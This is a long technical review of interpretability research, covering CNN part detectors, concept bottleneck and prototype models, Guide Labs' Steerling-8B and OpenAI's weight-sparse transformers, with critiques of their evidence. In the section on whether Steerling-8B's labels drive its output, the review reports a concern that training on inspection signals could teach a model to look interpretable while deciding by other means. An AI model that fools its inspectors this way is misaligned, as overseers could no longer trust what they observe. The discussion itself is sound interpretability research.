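Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested whether filters in R-CNN's version of AlexNet detect object parts, using 105 labelled parts from 16 PASCAL categories. Their program adjusted each filter's boxes to fit the parts, searched for the best combination of filters for each part, and looked only inside the boxes of objects from the training set. These steps made detection much easier, but only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision (AP) of 30. A single filter detected people's heads with an AP of 58.2, while the best combination for feet reached only 2.6. The network had mostly learned parts that were large or that helped to identify the object.

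The researchers then showed annotators the ten strongest responses of each filter within each category and asked whether at least seven had something in common. They also removed filters one at a time to find which were decisive, meaning that the score for a category clearly dropped without them. On average, nine of the 256 filters were decisive for each category.

| What the filter responded to | All filters | Decisive filters |
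|---|---|---|
| A part that people can name | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing consistent | 78% | 18% |

Named parts were therefore rare overall but common where they mattered most, which may be why earlier researchers, looking at a few striking examples, thought networks contained many of them. Some filters also responded to different parts in different categories, such as one that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

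Looking only at the strongest responses, as some of the studies did, can also make a unit seem more selective than it is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet that looks like a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the monarchs in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. At a threshold low enough to include most monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

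The last figure is less bad than it sounds because only about one image in 580 was a monarch. A unit that responded to even a few per cent of other images would therefore produce far more false alarms than hits. Gale and colleagues also tested mostly whole-object categories, and a good wing detector would fail such a test. Their results are strong evidence against calling these units object detectors, but weaker evidence against calling them part detectors.

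Meaning may also lie in combinations of units. Jianyu Wang, Alan Yuille and their colleagues took the responses of all the units in a layer at each position and grouped positions with similar responses. Image patches in the same group tended to look alike, and the researchers called the groups "visual concepts". Kortylewski and colleagues built the parts of their occlusion model in a similar way. In an ordinary network, these groups are a description added after training, because the later layers use the original responses and not the groups. The groups helped explain the network's classifications only when Kortylewski and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that used them.

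### What the switch cost

The clearest loss was the grammar models' exact sum. R-CNN's final SVM also adds up weighted numbers, but it uses 4,096 of them, and each depends on the image through several layers and millions of weights. Removing filters shows that they matter but doesn't divide the score among them. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, the average score for the correct category was 69.2. Removing the decisive filters lowered it by 48.6, and removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. These drops add up to 77.4, more than the whole score, so they can't be shares of it.

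The parse was also lost. In the person grammar, the parse described which parts of the body were visible, while in an ordinary DPM it was a set of rectangles.

It is much less clear that the switch from DPMs to networks made parts less meaningful. The DPM's parts had no specified meaning, and some of AlexNet's decisive filters corresponded to parts that people could name. None of these studies tested a DPM's filters in the same way, although it would be easy to show annotators the ten strongest responses of each part filter. If they recognised a named part in most of them, the DPM would have been more transparent than it appears here.

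Replacing the models with labelled parts meant losing more transparency, since they combined a readable structure with parts that people had chosen. At detecting people in PASCAL 2010, R-CNN with adjusted boxes reached an AP of 58.1, about nine points more than poselets or the person grammar. Researchers who switched to it gave up a readable parse and, in the grammar's case, a score they could mostly trace by adding up its terms.

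## Can a network be made to decide through concepts that people can name?

When vision researchers switched to convolutional networks, they gave up scores that they could trace term by term. Others have since tried to build that property back into networks, and much of the recent work is on language models. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey these attempts. They call a design intrinsically interpretable only if its readable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing a component changes the output. They sort the designs into five families:

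| Design family | What people can read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The mathematical form of each step | Less flexible and slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal quantities that stand for named concepts | Needs labels or loses capability |
| Representational decomposability | Separate components for separate factors, such as the senses of a word | Factors are hard to keep apart without many labels |
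| Explicit modularisation | Which specialised module handled the input | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | The few connections or units in use | Harder to train, and may lose capability |

The generalised additive model of 1986 is an early example of functional transparency. Its score is

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ),

where each function fᵢ depends on a single input, so one can plot it and read off its effect. Like a DPM's score, this is an exact sum, but it cannot represent inputs that matter only in combination. In the third family, a Backpack language model gives every word several fixed vectors, roughly one for each sense, and adds them up with weights that depend on the context. The fourth family consists mostly of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to a few subnetworks. Their designers usually train the router to spread the work evenly,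 so an expert need not correspond to any topic. The fifth includes transformers trained with most of their connections set to zero.

According to the survey, researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, and they have no agreed way to measure how interpretable a design is. Concept alignment is the family closest to the old models with labelled parts, because people usually choose the names before training.

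### A layer of named concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It splits a network in two. The first half, φ, converts an input x into a short list of concept values, c. The second half, ψ, predicts the answer y from that list alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c).

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be a yellow breast and a hooked beak, and the answer would be the species. Each training picture needs labels for the concepts as well as the species, and training reduces the sum of two errors,

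L = L_task(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ L_concept(φ(x), c*),

where c* stands for the true concept labels and λ sets how much they matter.

A person can also correct a concept's value by hand. Suppose the score for one species is 3 × (yellow breast) + 1 × (hooked beak). The bird is in shade, so the network gives the yellow breast a value of 0.2 and the beak 0.9, and the score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. A birdwatcher who can see that the breast is yellow sets its value to 1, and the score rises to 3.9. Nobody could do this with R-CNN, because none of the 4,096 numbers it passed to its classifier had a name.

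Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. Their best bottleneck model misclassified about 20% of the birds, compared with about 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network. How much accuracy the bottleneck loses, if any, therefore depends on whether the concept list contains what the task requires. Doctors already grade arthritis by features such as the narrowing of the joint, but the 112 bird concepts leave out some of what distinguishes the 200 species.

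### Concepts that carry extra information

The bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the concept values, but not that those values mean only what their names suggest. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the network gives this concept a value of 0.98 for one species and 0.94 for the other. Both values match the label, but the second half of the network can tell the species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.96. The first half has used the decimals to pass on other information, such as the shape of the tail. A person who reads "black wings" as the reason for the answer is therefore misled. Correcting the value to 1 also causes errors, because the network then classifies birds of both species as the first.

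Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the concept's value, but the concept's name describes only part of what that value encodes. This is like labeling a filter in a part-based detector "head" when it also responds to collars.

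One remedy is to train the two halves separately and give the second half the true labels, so that it never learns to use the decimals. On the bird photographs, this raised the error from about 20% to 24%. Other designers accept that the list of concepts is incomplete. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models, which add a side channel of unnamed quantities so that the network no longer has to encode extra information in the named ones. CB-LLM, a language model of this type, is also trained so that its side channel contains nothing about the named concepts. The side channel restores accuracy, but part of the decision then depends on unnamed quantities. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector rather than a single number, which improves accuracy but also seems to allow more leakage.

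### Pictures instead of names

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, comes closest to the old part models. It explains a classification by showing which patches of the image resemble which patches from the training images. For example, it might classify a bird as a certain species because its head looks like one training bird's head and its wing looks like another's.

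The network starts with ordinary convolutional layers, which describe each patch of the image by a list of numbers, z. It also learns a set of prototypes, p₁, p₂ and so on, which are lists of the same length, with ten for each species. The similarity of an image to prototype j is

sⱼ = max over patches z of log[ (‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + δ) ],

where δ is a small constant. This is large when some patch lies close to the prototype. The score for a species is then a weighted sum of the similarities. This resembles a DPM's score, but ProtoPNet has no anchors or deformation costs, so a beak counts just as much below the tail as above the breast. A 2022 successor, Deformable ProtoPNet, divides each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift relative to each other.

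Nobody labels the prototypes. Training pulls each one towards patches from its own species and away from patches of other species, then replaces it with the nearest real patch from its own species, so every prototype has a picture that people can look at. On cropped bird photographs, adding prototypes to a network lowered its accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and some older networks became more accurate.

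ProtoPNet's weakness is that two patches can be similar to the network but look nothing alike to people, as Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021. By changing photographs too slightly for a person to notice, they made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly. Ordinary JPEG compression could also mislead the network. HOG had the same problem when it gave a patch of water nearly the same features as a car. ProtoPNet's sum of similarities is exact, but an ordinary network computes each similarity, and a picture of the prototype doesn't show which of its properties mattered.

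Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first changes the colour, texture or shape of a training patch and measures how much its similarity to the prototype falls, to show whether a match depends mostly on colour, for example. This is a post-hoc explanation, which the model's designers had hoped to make unnecessary. The second, PIP-Net (2023), trains the network to assign the same prototype to two altered copies of a patch. This should make the network ignore differences that people ignore, but only if the alterations include those differences.

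### Steerling-8B

These image classifiers used at most a few thousand concepts or prototypes. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck of about 33,700 named concepts.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B learned by filling in tokens that its developers had hidden, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens at a time. At each position, its main network produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, which multiplies it by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

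h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, comes from the known concepts, which have names. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network predicts from h. The second part, û, works in the same way for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score for token y splits exactly:

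score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

Each known concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the prediction of word y, so one can rank the concepts by their contribution to each word. The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position, which keeps the ranking short.

The named concepts came from a largely automatic process. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and then merged near-duplicates. It then trained a program to label the whole training collection with these concepts. They range from broad topics to matters of style, and 38% are about science.

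A label states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not at which token. Training therefore combines the activations kₜ of a concept at all the tokens t in the passage into

k_passage = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ).

If a concept has an activation of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere, its value for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training compares this value with the label, so the positions of the concepts are latent variables, like the positions of the parts in a DPM.

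Other parts of the training objective push the discovered concepts to reconstruct what the known concepts miss, without repeating what they contain. To discourage leakage, the developers at first gave the output layer the true concept labels instead of the model's predictions, then mixed the two. In a smaller model, when they let the share of true labels fall to zero early in training, accuracy hardly changed, but the tokens that each concept promoted matched its name much less well, scoring about 2.6 instead of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

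Guide Labs also checked whether people could recognise the concepts. Annotators read lists of words typical of each of 100 concepts, and they rated the list as a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people gave the automatic names an average score of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic names therefore describe the text they label reasonably well. But the annotators judged words from the training text, so these tests did not measure how the model uses the concepts.

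### What share goes through named concepts?

For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs reports a concept contribution of 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The formula is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|),

averaged over many predictions. The figure combines the named and the discovered concepts, so it doesn't reveal how much of a prediction goes through concepts with names. Since training tells the discovered concepts to absorb whatever the named ones leave out, their share could be large.

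Some discovered concepts are easy to name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. But people named these concepts after training, as researchers did with the units of AlexNet, so this is post-hoc interpretation. It is easier than usual because each concept has its own vector and its effect on the output can be calculated exactly.

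The formula also ignores the signs of the contributions. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is then 10/11, or 91%, even though the two concept terms cancel and the whole score comes from the residual. It is unclear how often this happens in Steerling-8B.

A better test is to remove the residual and measure what the model can still do. Guide Labs reports in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the known and discovered concepts together carry most of the information those benchmarks require.

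Training without a residual was much less successful. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described a strict bottleneck, in which every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. In the later report's comparison of small models, the model without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, while the model with one scored about 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the strict bottleneck removed almost half of the small model's advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this loss, which makes Steerling-8B a hybrid model in the survey's terms.

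### Does the cost grow with scale?

The developers' main claim is that interpretability has a small, fixed cost that does not grow as models get larger. To test it, they trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module. One kind predicted the next token and the other filled in hidden tokens. For each of four computing budgets, they trained between four and six sizes of model and estimated the lowest error, L, that the budget C could achieve. They then fitted a curve of the form

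L(C) = a · C^α,

where a more negative α means that error falls faster as computing power grows.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in hidden tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Guide Labs does not conclude that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake ordinary ones, although these numbers imply it if taken literally. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models with concepts unusually poor, so the later improvement looks steeper. For the same reason, the curves can't establish that the penalty for using concepts is fixed, but they show no sign of it growing in the range where both kinds of model exist.

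The models with concepts were trained with 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of 31, and the largest ordinary model used 10²⁰. That range is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude of compute" in the report's abstract. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², almost 250 times as much as the largest of the other models with concepts, and it has no matching ordinary model. The developers instead compared it with a forecast from the small models. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the forecast of 2.61. This makes a sudden collapse at large scale unlikely, but because the forecast was also for models with concepts, the comparison cannot measure how much the concepts themselves increase the error.

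The report also finds that models become more interpretable with scale. Larger models predicted the concept labels better, kept known and discovered concepts more separate, and relied less on the residual. Training directly rewards all three, so improvement with more training is to be expected. The fourth measure is more informative because training does not target it. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit the concept's name, and the ratings also rose with scale, reaching 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B.

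### Against models trained on more compute

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of their average score. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
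| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. It had scored 14.0 before its developers noticed that it was weak at mathematics and added the subject to the last stage of training. The other four models are 8 to 16 points ahead on average. All six comparison models are old by the standards of late 2026.

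The table shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, which was not obvious beforehand. It provides little evidence of how much the module reduces a model's ability, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and design. Steerling-8B lost some ability during training because its developers hid too many of the tokens, a problem unrelated to concepts. Comparing it with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same schedule would isolate the module's effect, but training that model at 8 billion parameters would take roughly as much computing as training Steerling-8B.

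### Do the labels drive the output?

All the figures so far come from the developer. Outside reactions have focused on whether the named concepts determine what the model writes. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels "could make the model appear interpretable" even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce the right signals while making its decisions some other way. Its author had read only the announcement and asked specialists for their views.

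Guide Labs partly answers this question by making the concept vectors part of the sum that produces the output. Raising one activation while holding everything else fixed therefore changes the scores by exactly the predicted amount. Labeling an ordinary network from outside doesn't guarantee this.

But the residual makes this guarantee weaker than it sounds. By definition, ε is h minus the other two parts, so adding all three gives back h, whatever the concepts are. One could give the known concepts random activations, recalculate the residual, and get the same text with a different explanation that still added up exactly. So the exact sum is no evidence that the labels matter. Better evidence is that training randomly drops parts of the residual, which forces the model to put useful information into the concepts, and that the finished model does well on several benchmarks without the residual.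 Even so, that performance might depend mostly on the discovered concepts rather than the known ones.

One can also test the labels by using them to control the model. The developers chose 72 concepts at random, added each concept's vector inside the network, and had a language model score the resulting text for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The two scores, each from 0 to 2, had a harmonic mean of 1.020. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 1.156. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own activation stayed near zero however strongly the developers added its vector. They thought this was because the model had never encountered such additions in training, so they included some in the last stage, and the score rose to 1.148. This improvement required training the model to respond to its own concepts, and the result was still no better than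 the earlier score for prompting.

In an outside test of Steerling-8B, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability without actionability*) gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether its answers identified those who needed urgent care. It caught 47 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor and missed 85. For each case, the researchers then picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed cases of the same kind. Setting these concepts to zero fixed 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the correct answers. Setting each one near the top of its range in the caught cases fixed 19 and spoiled 24. Setting random concepts to zero fixed 26 and spoiled 29, which was not significantly different from setting the chosen ones to zero.

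That is a poor result for a model promoted for its control through concepts. When the researchers set all the chosen concepts to the same value, trying five values from 0 to 1, zero worked best. If these concepts help the model notice danger, a higher value should have worked better. The researchers had more success with an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a direction they had extracted from it after training fixed 19 of its 79 misses and spoiled only 4 of its 65 correct answers.

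The test has weaknesses. Steerling-8B was then a base model that Guide Labs had not yet trained to follow instructions, and a program judged its answers by searching for keywords, such as words for emergencies. Changing random concepts altered 55 of the 132 verdicts, which suggests that the answers were already unstable. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, although the library is general and only about 8% of it is medicine. They chose concepts that were correlated with correct answers, instead of using Steerling-8B's own sum to find the concepts responsible for its answers.

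The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these concepts to correct mistakes than against the explanations themselves. Even if a concept contributes exactly 0.3 to the score of one word, a doctor may have no way to use it to change the model's assessment of a patient, because that assessment depends on many words and on the opaque network below the concept module. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

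Guide Labs could answer much of the forum objection with two tests, one removing the known concepts and the other removing the discovered ones. Both would leave out the residual and measure how far the benchmark scores fall. If the model still worked well with only its known concepts, that would be strong evidence that it decides largely through named concepts. If it worked equally well with only the discovered concepts, the named ones would be adding little.

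## Can a language model be trained so that its circuits are readable?

Steerling-8B's named concepts are near the end of the model, and the network that computes them is as opaque as any other. A more ambitious approach is to train the whole network so that people can follow its calculations from input to output. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In an ordinary language model, even a simple task can involve too many neurons and connections for anyone to follow.

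### Why one neuron does many jobs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input such as being in French or containing a number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing several features with the same neurons.

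"Toy Models of Superposition" trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, a network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the network reads a feature by taking a dot product with its arrow. If only feature A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading for A is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for the other two features are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting about 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if both of A's neighbours are present and A is not, the reading for A is 0.62, and the correction still leaves about 0.31. Such collisions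 are uncommon when features are rare, so sharing dimensions is worth the occasional error.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that ordinary networks may roughly approximate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but they were unsure how far their toy results applied to real networks. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the idea on a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its layers had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This is good evidence that compression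 can produce mixed neurons, although it does not show that all of them arise this way.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this sharing by training models in which almost all the weights are exactly zero. (A different group wrote the survey of five design families.) Each neuron in these models can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things.

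The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they learned from Python code that other language models had written. After each training step, the program keeps the k largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

W ← keepₖ(W + ΔW),

where ΔW is the usual correction to the weights. Training begins with every weight in use, and k shrinks over about the first half. The program calculates corrections for the zeros too, so a lost connection can return if its correction is large enough. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

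The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. A pruning program gives every node a switch mᵢ, either 1 or 0, and replaces the node's activation xᵢ with

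mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ,

where x̄ᵢ is its average over the training data. A node that is switched off therefore still outputs a number, but the number carries no information about the current input. The program sets the switches to minimise

task error + c · Σ mᵢ,

where c is the price of keeping a node. Gao and colleagues usually compared circuits at an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

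### How the model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
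2. In a later layer, an attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. The query is a positive constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening mark.
3. The head copies a "value" from the opening mark to the current token. The value comes from the second neuron and shows which kind of mark it was.
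4. A positive value raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

If q is the query, and kₜ and vₜ are the key and value at token t, the head's output is

Σ wₜvₜ, where wₜ = exp(q · kₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ).

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) ≈ 0.94. If the value is 1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 at the other tokens, the output is 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

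Every piece of this circuit has a definite role, which gives it the appeal of a grammar's readable parse. But people worked out those roles after training, as they did for the parts of a DPM. Although sparsity guarantees that there are few connections to inspect, people still have to investigate what each one means. The circuit's main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which are used to close strings, and some of its nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

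A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Other tokens lower this average, so the researchers predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure supports their explanation much more than reproducing answers the model already gave.

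Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and analyzed them by hand. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. They found only a partial explanation for the third, which tracks whether a variable is a piece of text or a set.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted the training text equally well. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training could select from more possible connections.

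Training language models to have readable circuits has so far worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Beyond that, the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use, according to Gao and colleagues. Some of this is probably avoidable, since many neurons end up never activating and the training code was not written for speed. The rest is due to hardware. Graphics chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. The H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Scattered zeros break up the blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply by the zeros than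 to skip them. Skipping becomes worthwhile when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, but the training method still calculates corrections for every weight, including the zeros.

Hooker's hardware lottery fits this case better than it fits the DPM, which ran well on graphics chips. Even so, Gao and colleagues doubt that special chips would close the gap. A chip that routes each weight separately needs area for wiring, which leaves less for arithmetic.

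*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concludes that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", those of the most advanced systems. In a forum post about the paper, the team says its main goal is a moderate-sized model that people can fully understand, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The team hopes that this model's circuits would show what to look for in stronger models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. Researchers could find more efficient training methods or extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

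For the second of these, the researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense one that is already trained, and connect the two with "bridges". At each layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, the researchers also run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and train the hybrids' output to match the dense model's.

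They tested this on a dense model with four layers. They gave it code in which a double quotation mark opened a string, and set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to the value it would have had for a single quotation mark. When they carried this change across a bridge to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a very small model, so they show only that the method can work. Used this way, the sparse model is also a form of post-hoc interpretation, because even though it is readable by design, someone must still show that it describes the dense model faithfully.

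### Did pruning find the circuits or build them?

In 2026 a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But the replication raised doubts about whether the circuits described what the full models were doing.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. Switching off most of a network can evidently create abilities that the full network does not use.

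Some nodes also changed meaning between the full model and the pruned one. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. In another circuit, the full model used an attention head to find the name in the sentence, but the pruned model spread the head's attention evenly and relied on values that were large only at names.

A third test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. In all the examples used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name to choose the opposite pronoun. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method.

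These results are a serious problem for pruning but a smaller one for sparse training. They don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication replaced the activations of deleted nodes with zero instead of their average. Its author thought using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have been much larger, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

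The evidence for OpenAI's string and bracket circuits goes beyond low error after pruning. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the circuits by changing individual activations, and deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The failure on long lists also occurred in the full model. However, they acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

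The 16-fold difference is more vulnerable to the criticism because it depends entirely on pruning. Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the comparison with a pruning method that requires each remaining node to behave as it does in the full model. If the difference shrank to a factor of two, for example, there would be little reason to use 100 times as much compute for a sparse model.

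### One weight at a time

Sparse models can also be tested without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights have a simple explanation that holds across all kinds of text. Their program sets one weight to zero and finds where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

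To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs. It then does the same for all the other places. A rule's score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

where recovery is the share of the damage repaired in the first case and inverse is the share repaired in the second. Suppose that restoring a weight where the rule applies repairs 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 20%. The score is then the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text does not count.

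| Model | Weights explained on new text | Weights passing a stricter test on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. On the stricter test, the sparse one had more than six times as many explainable weights.

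That is evidence that sparsity makes networks easier to read, and it doesn't depend on the disputed circuits. But a dense model spreads its computation across so many weights that each one has little effect, so testing them one at a time puts the dense model at a disadvantage. Groups of its weights might be easier to explain than single weights.

Most weights in the sparse models also failed the stricter test. Some may have failed because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in OpenAI's string circuit scored −0.98 with rules about the current token alone and 0.83 with rules that could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore consider their figures a lower bound. They also point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

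### Cheaper designs

Other designs keep ordinary weights and try to make the neurons themselves easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that each layer applies to its neurons. Their version multiplies the list of responses x by its softmax, which turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Large responses suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), is almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors putting each feature in a single neuron.

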